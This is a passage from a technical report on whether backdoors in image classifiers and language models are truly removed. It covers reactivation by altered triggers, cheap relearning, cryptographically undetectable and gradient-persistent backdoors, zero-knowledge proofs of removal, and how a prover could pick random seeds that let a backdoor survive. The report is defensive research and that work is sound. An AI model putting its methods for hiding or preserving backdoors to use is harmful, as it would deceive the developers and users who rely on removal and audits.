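The ASR can fall to zero while a backdoor remains, as the toy backdoor unit v · max(0, u · h − b) shows. With u = (3, 4), b = 10 and v = 1, a triggered prompt with activations h = (2.2, 1.6) gives an output of 3. Suppose the planted behaviour appears when the output is at least 2, and a removal stage raises b to 12.5. The trigger now gives only 0.5, so the ASR falls to zero. But another prompt with h = (2.5, 2) gives 3, which is enough to produce the behaviour. Further training on a few triggered examples would only have to lower b to 11 to make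 the original trigger work again.

Removal can therefore mean at least three things:

1. The original trigger no longer works.
2. No input that anyone has tested produces the planted behaviour.
3. The model cannot relearn the behaviour cheaply, meaning with much less training than a clean model would need.

The repaired toy unit meets the first condition and fails the other two.

### Other inputs that produce the planted behaviour

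Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tested the second condition on image classifiers with four kinds of backdoor. They first averaged the network's features, just before its final layer, over clean images and over the same images with the trigger. The difference gives a direction for the backdoor:

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

For a backdoor triggered by a small patch, they moved the features of clean images along d. When the features had moved 60% as far as the real trigger moves them, the network already gave the attacker's class a probability of about 90%. They then searched for small changes to clean images that would have the same effect without the trigger.

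The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 after two defences, BAN and neural attention distillation (NAD). BAN fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so chance level is about 10%.

| Backdoor | BAN, original trigger | BAN, other inputs | NAD, original trigger | NAD, other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Slight warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
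| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Trigger specific to each image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Knowing the trigger was not enough to remove the backdoor. When the team fine-tuned the models on triggered images with correct labels, the original trigger mostly stopped working, but other inputs often remained highly effective. Training on those other inputs did no better. For three of the four backdoors on CIFAR-10, a new search on the retrained models succeeded more than 95% of the time.

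These results do not prove that the backdoors survived. Clean classifiers also make mistakes on suitably altered images, and Abad and colleagues did not run their search on a clean model. They argue that their inputs differ from ordinary altered images because they are linked to d. This argument is only partly convincing. They also found that d points strongly towards the attacker's class in the final layer, so almost any image altered to resemble that class would probably move along d.

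Zhu, Liang and Wu did include clean models in an earlier study, *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024). They slightly altered triggered images and tested them on models treated with six defences. For the four strongest defences, the original triggers had average ASRs of 2% to 7% on CIFAR-10. The altered triggers reached 85% to 96% when the attacker could see the weights, and 43% to 75% when the attacker could only query the model.

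On CIFAR-10, the altered triggers worked 94% of the time on the treated models for an attacker who could see the weights, but they also worked 85% of the time on clean models with the same architecture. Much of the effect on CIFAR-10 therefore did not depend on a backdoor. The gap was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, where the rates were 71% on treated models and 40% on clean ones. Across four combinations of architecture and dataset, the averages were 79% on treated models and 62% on clean ones.

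Zhu and colleagues also looked inside the models. They measured how similar each layer's backdoor-related activations were to those of the untreated model, on a scale where the untreated model scores 1 and a clean model scores 0:

BEC = (1/N) Σ_l (S_l(treated) − S_l(clean)) / (1 − S_l(clean))

S_l is the similarity to the untreated model at layer l, and N is the number of layers. Feature shift tuning, which resets the last layer, scored high on this coefficient even though its average attack success rate (ASR) was only 2.4%. This suggests that the reset disconnected the backdoor's features from the attacker's target class but left most of those features in place. Backdoors were usually easier to reactivate in models with higher scores. A developer with a suspect model cannot compute the coefficient, because it requires the trigger and a clean model.

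*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that something specific to the backdoor remains. Its altered triggers raised the attack success rate of treated models by 66 percentage points on average but had little effect on clean models.

### How quickly further training restores a backdoor

Min and colleagues also tested the third condition by training each treated model for five more passes over 1,000 images, one to ten of which contained the trigger. The table gives average ASRs across four backdoors for a small image network on CIFAR-10.

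| Model | Before the extra training | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU (adversarial training) | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning that also perturbs the weights) | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF (reconstructs a trigger, then unlearns it) | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger and correct labels | 1.3% | 2.2% |

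All five methods that did not use the real trigger, including the group's own feature shift tuning, looked successful before the extra training and failed after it. The extra training barely changed the clean model, so it cannot have planted a new backdoor.

To find out why, the team mixed the weights of each treated model with those of the backdoored one:

W(t) = (1 − t) W_backdoored + t W_treated

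The ASR of the model trained on the real trigger stayed at 2% or less until t fell below 0.2, when more than 80% of the weight came from the backdoored model. For the others, it rose above 20% once t was below 0.5. Those treatments had stopped at weights where the trigger failed, but a small change toward the backdoored model's weights restored the backdoor.

Fine-tuning with the real trigger prevented rapid relearning in this study, but in experiments by Abad and colleagues, other inputs still activated the backdoor after similar training. The models and settings differed, but the contrast suggests that a treatment can meet the third condition but not the second.

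In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) found the same weakness in language models. They planted backdoors in adapters (small added matrices) for several open-weight models. Weight editing lowered the ASR on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters from 60.4% to zero. They then trained the treated adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the ASR rose to between 91.7% and 100% for most methods, including fine-pruning, adversarial neuron pruning and NEEDLE, the method of Kim and colleagues that uses the known trigger.

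The clean base model was still at 0% after one pass, but after two it had also reached 100%. A useful measure of relearning is therefore the difference between the treated model and a clean one after the same amount n of poisoned training:

G(n) = ASR_treated(n) − ASR_clean(n)

For most methods, G was above 90 percentage points after one pass and zero after two. A test that used only two passes would have shown nothing about the backdoor, because any model would have failed it. Min and colleagues used very few poisoned images for the same reason, since ten images with the patch trigger would have noticeably raised a clean model's ASR.

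### Defences that held up

Min and colleagues proposed a remedy called path-aware minimization. It uses reconstructed triggers, and at each step it computes the gradient at a point moved from the current weights W back towards the backdoored weights W_0:

W + ρ (W_0 − W) / ‖W_0 − W‖

A larger ρ moves the point closer to the backdoored model, so training continues to counter the backdoor after the current weights have stopped showing it. After the extra training, the average attack success rate was below 5% in every CIFAR-10 setting and 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy fell by about two points on CIFAR-10 and almost five on Tiny-ImageNet.

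The researchers used ρ = 0.5 for two of the CIFAR-10 backdoors and 0.9 for the other two. A developer who doesn't know the backdoor can't choose ρ to suit it, but the researchers report that results vary little once ρ exceeds 0.3. They suggest choosing ρ by accuracy on clean data, which a developer can measure without knowing the backdoor.

The method also depends on how well the reconstructed triggers match the real ones. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, argue that this dependence limits the method against backdoors whose features overlap with those of the ordinary task. Their alternative, BI-BAU, searches for changes to an image that resemble the backdoor's effect but preserve the image's content, then trains the model to resist them. They report that BI-BAU kept the ASR low under reactivation attacks,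 while brief retraining raised the ASR above 80% in most cases for three leading defences. These results do not include an independent test of BI-BAU.

Other recent results are more modest. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that altered triggers succeeded less than half the time in half of its test scenarios, and so at least half the time in the rest. SAU, one of the three defences it compared, was less vulnerable. But SAU was also one of the three defences that failed the retraining test of Zhu, Wei and colleagues, so resistance to altered triggers does not guarantee resistance to relearning.

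Yang and colleagues took models that process images and text and, after backdoor removal, retrained them on 10 to 500 poisoned samples. In models treated with fine-pruning, 50 samples were enough to restore a high attack success rate. The rate rose substantially more slowly in models treated with the team's own projection method, which needs the weights from before the attack.

Fu and Gao's defence similarly assumes a clean base model, and it fills the space left by the backdoor with directions from a harmless adapter. The attack success rate stayed at 0% after one pass of training on poisoned data and rose to 43% after two, less than half the clean base model's rate after the same training. They conclude that a method that only subtracts from an adapter can at best restore the clean base model, which would itself learn the backdoor in two passes.

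No one has yet shown that any of these defences achieves lasting removal of a backdoor from a language model whose pre-training is suspect. Latent adversarial training only partly slowed the relearning of suppressed knowledge, and adding heavy noise before distillation slowed it more, but neither experiment involved a backdoor.

### Which condition matters for which model

The second condition matters most for a model that a company will deploy unchanged, because attackers outside the company can choose the model's inputs but can't retrain its weights. A backdoor that returns only after further training does no harm in this case. If the backdoor came from an unaware attacker, the first condition may be nearly enough, because that attacker will probably keep using the original trigger.

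When a trigger stops working, an adaptive attacker can look for a better one. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues altered triggers using models treated with three defences, then tried them on models treated with three others. The average attack success rates ranged from 70% to nearly 100%. Attacking a proved stage would be easier, because the attacker could run the public procedure P on their own copy of the backdoored model and look for inputs that still work.

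These figures come from image models, and such searches are harder in text. They may also find only generic jailbreaks, as Hughes and colleagues' searches did. A jailbreak is harmful whether or not the model has a backdoor, but finding one is little evidence of whether removal worked, because a clean model may be just as vulnerable.

The third condition matters for a model that someone will fine-tune again, which includes most open-weight models and any model that customers can adapt. A few poisoned samples in the new training data could restore an old backdoor even if they were too few to create one. An attacker who can insert enough samples can plant the backdoor in a clean model too, so removal helps only against attackers who can insert fewer.

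Training on harmless data can also bring a backdoor back, as in the Llama replications of *Sleeper Agents*. A developer who plans further training should therefore test the model both before and after it.

### What a credible removal test would report

Published tests often fall short of what these cases require. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, and over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, two datasets of small images. Only 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences reported accuracy on clean data.

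A developer cannot run these tests on the unknown backdoor itself. They can run them on copies of the suspect model in which other people have planted test backdoors. A credible report would include:

- Results for triggers and behaviours that the designers of the stage did not use when choosing its settings. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), a study of document search, defenders planted their own backdoor and trained it away. Its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, but the original backdoor persisted.
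- Results against people who know the procedure and try to plant a backdoor that survives it. Simple backdoors belong in the test too, because Abad, Krček and colleagues found that some defences failed against them.
- A search for other inputs that produce the planted behaviour, with the same search on a clean model for comparison.
- Several random seeds and enough prompts. The ASR of Fu and Gao's best defence after two passes was 25% on 12 prompts but 43% on 50 prompts and three seeds.
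- Retained ability, broken down by task. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) argues that an overall accuracy score can hide losses in individual classes. For a language model, the breakdown should include refusals and less common languages. The report should also say what the stage does to a model that never had a backdoor.
- Relearning at several amounts of further training, with both clean and poisoned data, and a clean model as the control.

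The number of test backdoors limits what even a perfect result can establish. If a stage removes all n backdoors in a random sample, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for backdoors of that kind is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 9.5% for 30 backdoors and about 1% for 300. The calculation assumes that the unknown backdoor comes from the same population as the test backdoors, which an adaptive attacker would try to prevent.

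## Does a proof that the stage ran certify that no backdoor remains?

Tests on planted backdoors can at best bound a stage's failure rate for backdoors like the ones tested. Whether a zero-knowledge proof can do better depends on what statement it proves.

### Three statements about the released weights

Let f_θ'(x) be the answer that a model with the released weights θ' gives to input x. The statements are:

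- Execution proof: θ' = P(θ, D, r)
- Outcome proof: L(f_θ'(S)) = v, with v in an agreed range
- Absence certificate: H(x, f_θ'(x)) = 0 for every x in X

S is a finite list of test inputs, and L is a rule that turns the model's answers into a score v. H is 1 if an answer shows hidden behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and X is the stated class of inputs.

Execution and outcome proofs each describe one finite computation, which a developer can run and then prove, whereas an absence certificate must hold for every member of X. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and testing them on a single prompt at a thousand per second would take more than 30,000 years. Someone would also have to specify H, which is difficult when nobody knows what the backdoor does.

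A theorem about the procedure could take the place of this search. It would have the following form, where Θ is a class of suspect models and ε a small probability:

For every θ in Θ: Pr_r[P(θ, D, r) contains no hidden behaviour on X] ≥ 1 − ε

With such a theorem, a proof that the stage ran also certifies that no backdoor remains, provided that θ belongs to Θ, D meets the theorem's conditions and r is truly random. The condition on θ is the hardest to satisfy. The suspect model's origin is unproved, so Θ must include all possible weights, or at least be a class for which the verifier can check that θ is a member.

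The theorem must also guarantee that the resulting model is useful, because a procedure that ignores θ and always returns the same harmless but incapable network would satisfy the formula for every θ. The evidence for the five candidate procedures is experimental. The closest theoretical result so far shows that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor when the loss is strongly convex, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

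### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied how well an attacker can hide a backdoor in a model trained for a client. In its example, a bank outsources its loan classifier. The attacker keeps a secret key that can be used to alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

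They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Let h be a model from honest training, h̃ one from the attacker, and A any algorithm that runs in polynomial time. The definition requires:

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

The security parameter n roughly sets the length of the key. The function negl(n) shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in n. A can only query the model in the black-box version, but can read every weight in the white-box version.

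Black-box undetectable backdoors are possible in any classifier if one-way functions exist, which most of modern cryptography also assumes. The construction uses digital signatures, so anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

The white-box results are narrower, covering only two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. The hidden layer's weights stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the output layer. One result assumes that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers, and the other assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. In both, the attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A truthful execution proof of the whole training run would therefore not rule out the backdoor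 unless it also covered the source of those numbers.

If the assumptions hold, no efficient test that reads only the weights of these networks can pass most honestly trained models and fail every backdoored one, because it would tell the two apart, which the definition rules out. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about certificates of robustness to small input changes. The result doesn't extend to language models, but it makes it risky to assume that good enough inspection would find every backdoor.

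An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse one method, which averages the model's outputs over many noisy copies of each input while the model is in use. Two inputs less than a distance σ apart then get nearly the same output, whatever the model's weights. This comes close to certifying that no backdoor remains with a trigger that changes the input by much less than σ. However, a larger σ makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows σ can use a larger change. It is also unclear what σ should measure for a language model, whose trigger could be a whole sentence or a topic.

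### A backdoor that gradient descent cannot change

A client who can't detect a backdoor might still hope to disturb it with some further training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. They call a network with weights w persistent for a loss ℓ if:

∇ℓ(w) = 0

A theorem states that any network can be converted into one that computes the same function, has one extra layer and is persistent for every loss, meaning that any number of gradient descent steps leaves it unchanged.

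The new network contains three copies of the old one and a final unit that outputs their majority vote. All units are threshold gates, which output 1 if their weighted input reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Changing any one weight in a copy can change only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. Changing any single weight therefore doesn't change the output, so every entry of the gradient is zero.

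The theorem's conditions make it a poor description of a real language model:

- Current language models use smoother activation functions, through which small weight changes generally do affect the output.
- The conversion makes the whole network untrainable. A developer who fine-tuned it would see that neither the loss nor the weights ever moved.
- The loss may depend on the weights only through the network's output. Weight decay, a common addition that pulls weights towards zero, doesn't meet this condition.

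The signature-based backdoors are more worrying because only the part of the network that checks for the trigger has to resist training. Nobody without the key can find an input that switches this part on, so it gets no gradient if it ends in a threshold gate or a ReLU unit (which outputs zero for any negative input). The toy backdoor unit behaved the same way. The rest of the model could train normally, and the developer would notice nothing odd. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open how far white-box undetectable backdoors can also be made persistent.

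### Pruning, resets and distillation

The theorem covers gradient descent on the same weights, and its proof relies on changing one weight at a time. Latent adversarial training also uses gradient descent, and threshold gates would leave its search for a perturbation without a gradient to follow. The theorem does not cover procedures that change many weights at once or start from new ones.

Fine-pruning would probably defeat the majority vote. The three copies behave identically on clean data, so matching neurons have the same average activity and the same rank. If the neurons that carry the backdoor are idle on clean inputs, the developer deletes them from all three copies. An attacker could avoid this by building copies that compute the same function in different ways.

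For random resets, the answer depends on their strength. Suppose a reset breaks the backdoor in each copy independently with probability p, and a broken copy votes for the normal answer. The backdoor survives if at least two copies keep it, which has probability:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)²

This is 97% for p = 10%, 50% for p = 50% and 3% for p = 90%. The extra copies help the attacker only if the reset breaks each copy less than half the time. Shrinking all weights and thresholds by the same factor, without adding noise, would do nothing, because a threshold gate compares two numbers that have shrunk equally. But Lee and colleagues found that shrinking alone worked on their language models, so results for one type of network may not hold for another.

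In theory, distillation into a fresh network removes the cryptographic backdoor if whoever chooses the prompts and the seed doesn't have the key. As with the toy network, the student is free of the backdoor if the teacher's outputs on the distillation data are the same as they would be without it. When the prompts and seed are chosen without the key, distillation has only a negligible chance of hitting an input on which the backdoored teacher differs from the original model. Even the attacker who holds the key then can't use the backdoor in the student.

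This argument has the form of the missing theorem, and it works against a backdoor that gradient descent can't remove. But it covers only teachers whose backdoor is undetectable in this strong sense, and a verifier cannot check whether a suspect model is one of them. It doesn't cover the cruder backdoors that researchers have planted in language models, and students in the experiments of Mansurov and colleagues inherited some of those.

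### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, looked for guarantees that hold whatever the attacker did to the model. They compare the approach to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone needing to see them.

They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, runs the program to get x + u and y − u, and then runs it again to add the two results. Each of the three runs is wrong about 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly correct. The program never has to add x and y directly, so a wrong answer planted for that pair does no harm.

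The formal definition generalizes this. Let Q be the true distribution of inputs and correct labels. The defender specifies a distribution G_ideal of clean models for Q, such as the models that honest training would produce. A mitigator is a procedure that takes a suspect model f and outputs a cleaned model, and G(f) is the distribution of its output. It is secure if, for every f with an error of at most ε₀ on Q:

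dist(G(f), G_ideal) ≤ negl(s)

The cleaned model must also have an error of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability. The security parameter is s, and dist measures how far apart the two distributions are. In the strongest version, dist is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call this canonicalization. The procedure produces practically the same distribution of models whichever suspect model it starts from, so the attacker's choices don't influence the result. The suspect model only has to be accurate, which the defender can check on a random sample. The remaining assumption, about Q, is that the correct labels follow a sufficiently simple rule.

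Canonicalization doesn't quite certify that no backdoor remains, because even an honestly trained model can behave badly on strange inputs, and the definition allows this. It guarantees only that the attacker did not influence which inputs those are. For a customer worried about sabotage, this guarantee is probably more useful than a certificate that no backdoor remains. If a removal stage were a mitigator of this kind, an execution proof with honest samples and random numbers would be enough to establish the guarantee.

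### Which functions have guarantees

One guarantee covers functions of n yes/no inputs. Any such function can be written as a weighted sum of parities, which record whether the number of "yes" answers in some group of inputs is odd or even. The guarantee requires every non-zero weight to be at least τ in size, which is true of shallow decision trees. An accurate suspect model must then give noticeable weight to the same parities as the true function. The mitigator queries the suspect model to find these parities, then estimates their weights from fresh labelled samples. The mitigator therefore takes only the list of parities from the suspect model, and any sufficiently accurate model would have produced the same list.

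The suspect model must be very accurate, with an error of at most (τ/12)² for a yes/no output. For a decision tree of depth 7 on 128 input variables, τ is 1/64, so the model may be wrong on at most one input in about 590,000. The inputs must also be spread evenly over all possible combinations of the variables' values.

A second guarantee covers linear functions, using a procedure that corrects one answer at a time. To find the value at a point x*, the mitigator queries the suspect model at two random points on a line through x* and extrapolates to x*. It repeats this and takes the median of the results. For example, suppose the true rule is 2x + 1 and an attacker has made the model return 50 at x = 0. Querying the model at 3 and 5 gives 7 and 11, and extending the line through those points to x = 0 gives the correct answer, 1.

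Extrapolation magnifies small errors, so in the basic version the suspect model's answers on most inputs must be 20n times as accurate as the cleaned answer, where n is the number of input dimensions. For polynomials of degree d, the factor is on the order of (nd²)^d. This method also doesn't fit a removal stage, because it produces no cleaned weights θ'. Someone would have to run it, and prove that it ran, each time a user asked a question.

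Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also explain why no mitigator can work for every kind of data. A mitigator is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a clean model from scratch. If the suspect model already follows the true rule exactly, cleaning it amounts to learning that rule from queries instead of random examples. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that queries give essentially no advantage when the learner can assume nothing about the distribution of inputs. A useful mitigator therefore has to exploit some known structure in the data. The argument assumes that the defender can only query the model, so reading the weights might still help.

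Language models are far from meeting these conditions. Prompts aren't spread evenly over a known set, and no simple formula gives the correct answer to a prompt. Self-correction would also need a way to work out that answer from the model's answers to random, unrelated prompts. Rephrasing the prompt is a poor substitute, because an attacker can plant a backdoor that covers a whole topic, including every rephrasing. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues raise the same objection to averaging over noisy inputs, since an attacker can corrupt the model on every input near a chosen one.

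Of the five candidate procedures, distillation into a fresh network comes closest to canonicalization because it discards the suspect weights. To meet the definition, it would have to produce practically the same distribution of students from every accurate teacher. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest it doesn't, since students picked up preferences from their particular teachers.

### A later result on poisoned data

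Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether an attacker who only poisons data can plant a trigger rule that no defender could reconstruct. Let V(x) be 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker trains on a set S of m examples labelled according to V, and B is 1 if the resulting model shows the planted behaviour. A defender who has m such examples can run the same training and use:

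V'(x) = B(Train(S), x)

This reconstructs the rule about as accurately as the attacker's backdoor follows it. Poisoning can therefore plant only rules that can be learned from examples, and a defender can reconstruct any rule planted this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no configuration produced a backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

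The result assumes a supply of labelled triggered examples, so it is of little use to a developer who suspects a model has a backdoor but has never seen its trigger. Kaneko limits the claim to reconstruction, excluding detection and removal. The result also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, so it doesn't contradict the 2022 constructions. It could be useful after an incident, when logs may contain enough triggered inputs to reconstruct the rule. Developers could then use removal methods that need the trigger.

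### What an outcome proof adds

The zkLLMPoT system of Liang and colleagues is designed to produce outcome proofs for language models. It works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses the scoring rule L and the range of acceptable scores.
2. The trainer fixes the model's architecture and scoring computation, then commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test sequences S.
4. The trainer runs the committed model on S and proves that its score is v.
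5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if v is within the range.

The trainer commits to the weights before seeing the test sequences, so it can't adjust the weights to do well on them. The proof covers a run of the finished model and none of the training, so the time it takes (about a minute for models of just over a billion parameters) doesn't grow with the length of training. However, the proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to integers, so users would have to run that copy or have good reason to think that the rounding makes no difference.

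The scoring rule can measure ordinary prediction loss, refusals of harmful requests or the gap between two groups of inputs. It can also compare two committed models. A developer could use that comparison to prove that a removal stage preserved the model's general ability, which an execution proof doesn't show.

A good score on S says little about a rare trigger. If a trigger appears in a share q of ordinary prompts, the chance that k random prompts include it is:

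1 − (1 − q)^k

If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, 10,000 test prompts have about a 1% chance of including it. If the model behaves well on all 10,000, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than 0.03% of ordinary prompts. But an attacker chooses prompts deliberately, so a trigger that would appear in one ordinary prompt in a trillion can still work every time the attacker types it.

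Even a test that included the trigger might not reveal the backdoor. Suppose the score is the average loss over 1,000 answers of equal length, and the trigger raises the loss on one of them by 5. The average rises by only 0.005. Liang and colleagues cite changes of about 0.3 from training a model on a new subject, so a range set to detect differences of that size would let the backdoored model pass. Scoring the worst answer instead of the average would fix this, but the tester would still have to find the trigger.

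Keeping the weights secret also means the auditor sees only the score and so can't use gradients to search for triggers. If the backdoor is undetectable in the black-box sense, no efficient method of choosing test inputs will reveal it except by extreme luck. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

### From survival to remaining risk

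Without a theorem that P removes every backdoor in a suitable class, the most anyone can give is a probability. Let π be the probability that the suspect model has a working backdoor, and s the probability that such a backdoor survives P. If P adds no new backdoor, the remaining risk is:

R = π · s

The table assumes π is 5%. All its figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured π for released models and no experiment gives a reliable value of s for unknown backdoors.

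| Assumed survival | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| 95% | 4.75% |
| 20% | 1% |
| 20% for half of the backdoors, 90% for the half planted by adaptive attackers | 2.75% |

In the mixed case, adaptive attackers account for 2.25 of the 2.75 percentage points. Halving the survival rate of their backdoors, from 90% to 45%, would lower the total to about 1.6%, while halving the rate for the other backdoors, from 20% to 10%, would lower it only to 2.5%. A developer who improves a stage only against standard attacks may therefore gain little.

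The same calculation shows what an execution proof is worth. Without a proof, let c be the probability that the developer really ran the stage as described, and assume that a skipped stage leaves any backdoor intact. Then:

R = π · (c · s + 1 − c)

If c is 90% and a backdoor has a 20% chance of surviving the stage, the risk is 1.4%, and a proof that the stage ran lowers it to 1%. If the chance of survival is 95%, the proof lowers the risk only from 4.775% to 4.75%. A proof therefore reduces the risk very little when the stage is ineffective, however strong the cryptography.

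An outcome proof lowers the probability of a backdoor only if backdoored models fail the test more often than clean ones. If 99.5% of clean models and 99% of backdoored models pass, a pass lowers that probability from 5% to 4.98%.

A reported attack success rate (ASR) can't be used as s, the share of backdoors that still work after the stage, because an ASR describes a single backdoor. Suppose a stage treats ten backdoored models and leaves an average ASR of 10%. It may have removed nine backdoors completely and left one fully working, so that s is 10%. Or it may have left all ten working on 10% of triggered inputs. That might be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, in which case s is 100%. The ASR for one trigger can also be zero while a different trigger still works.

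Estimating s requires a count of backdoors and a definition of "working". Huang and colleagues came close to providing both when they reported that their best treatment lowered the ASR below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. Counting the remaining case as a survivor puts s at about 5%. But with 22 cases, the 95% upper limit is about 20%, even if the unknown backdoor resembles the ones they tested.

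## Who should choose the random numbers in a removal stage?

A backdoor survival rate measured in experiments applies to a real removal stage only if the stage draws its random numbers the same way the experiments did. An execution proof does not guarantee this, because the seed r in the statement θ' = P(θ, D, r) is another private input, and a prover who chooses it can search for a value that leaves the backdoor in place.

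### Where chance enters

| Procedure | What the seed decides | What a favourable seed could do for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Any fine-tuning or retraining | The order of the examples, and so which ones share a batch | Keep a backdoor that another order would have weakened |
| Partial reinitialization | Which weights to overwrite, and their new values | Spare the weights that carry the backdoor |
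| Latent adversarial training | Where each search for a perturbation starts, if the start is random | Start the searches where they miss the backdoor |
| Distillation | The student's first weights, and the tokens sampled from the teacher | Sample answers that carry more of the backdoor |

Plain averaging of two models needs no seed. Fine-pruning does, because fine-tuning follows the pruning.

Results can vary a lot between runs. In work by Dubiński and colleagues, for example, three student models that answered in French inherited their teacher's backdoor to very different degrees. Most experiments on removal used only a few seeds, so we can learn little from them about the luckiest seed out of several hundred.

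### Trying seeds in private

Suppose a backdoor survives the stage with a share p of all seeds. A prover who tries k seeds finds at least one surviving seed with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance that an honest run fails to remove the backdoor, is 1%, a prover who tries 300 seeds has about a 95% chance of finding one that fails. The prover has to run the stage 300 times but only has to prove the run they choose. If the prover is the attacker, they also know the trigger, so they can measure which run left the backdoor strongest.

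At a p of 0.01%, the attacker would need about 30,000 trials for the same chance, which takes a lot of compute if each trial is a full training stage. Some searches take far less. Suppose a backdoor depends on 50 weights, and the stage resets each weight with a probability of 20%, roughly the share that Pang and colleagues reset. A random mask misses all 50 about once in 70,000 draws, and an attacker who knows where those weights are can check a mask without training anything. For 100 weights, the chance is about one in 4.9 billion, but at a million checks a second the search would take less than an hour and a half on average.

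The prover has even more freedom if they can supply the random values directly. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) found that changing only the order of the training data could disrupt the training of small image and text classifiers, or even give an image classifier a backdoor. A removal stage should therefore derive every random value from one short seed, so that an attacker can only try different seeds.

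Committing to the seed doesn't stop a prover from trying many seeds first and choosing among them. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) defines a proof of training in which the prover commits to the data, the training randomness and the model, and proves that training on that data with that randomness produces the model. A prover who picked the randomness after 300 private trials would satisfy this definition.

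### Commit first, then draw

To prevent this search, the developer has to fix everything else before anyone knows the seed. A suitable protocol has six steps:

1. The developer publishes the procedure P with all its settings, including the rules that turn random numbers into masks, batches and so on.
2. The developer commits to the suspect weights θ, the data D, the code and any other model the stage uses, and enters these commitments, C, in a public log.
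3. After the log has recorded C, a source outside the developer's control supplies a random value R. This could be an auditor or a public beacon, which is a service that publishes fresh random values on a schedule.
4. The developer computes the seed r = H(C ‖ R), where H is a cryptographic hash function and ‖ joins two strings.
5. A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a long stream of random-looking numbers, expands r into all the random choices. The proof covers this expansion.
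6. The developer runs the stage and proves that C matches θ, D and the code, that r = H(C ‖ R), and that θ' = P(θ, D, r).

Steps 2 and 3 must happen in that order. If the developer knew R before committing, they could change one unimportant weight or add a blank line to D, which would change C and therefore the seed. They could try 300 such versions and log only the one that worked. They could also adapt the backdoor to the draw, for example by moving it to weights that the mask spares. If the settings were not also fixed in advance, an attacker could try 300 slightly different learning rates, which would work about as well as trying 300 seeds.

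Including C in the hash ties the seed to one model and one dataset, so a developer cannot reuse a favourable draw elsewhere. With a beacon, the protocol should also specify which release to use, such as the first one after the log entry, because otherwise the developer could wait for a value they like.

### Drawing the seed with an auditor

Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, built a joint draw for differentially private training, which adds random noise to each update so that the finished model reveals little about any one person's data. They worried that a company could rerun the training and keep the seed with the best accuracy, or choose unusually small noise, and still claim the full privacy guarantee.

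In their protocol, the company commits to its data and then to a random number k. The auditor replies with a random number a, and signs a hash of a and the commitment to k. The seed combines the two numbers bit by bit:

r = k ⊕ a

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match, so k = 1011 and a = 0110 give r = 1101. The company fixes k before it sees a, and the auditor never sees k, so neither can steer the result. The company then proves that it used r for the noise and the order of the data. The proof also checks the auditor's signature, so the company can't substitute another value for a.

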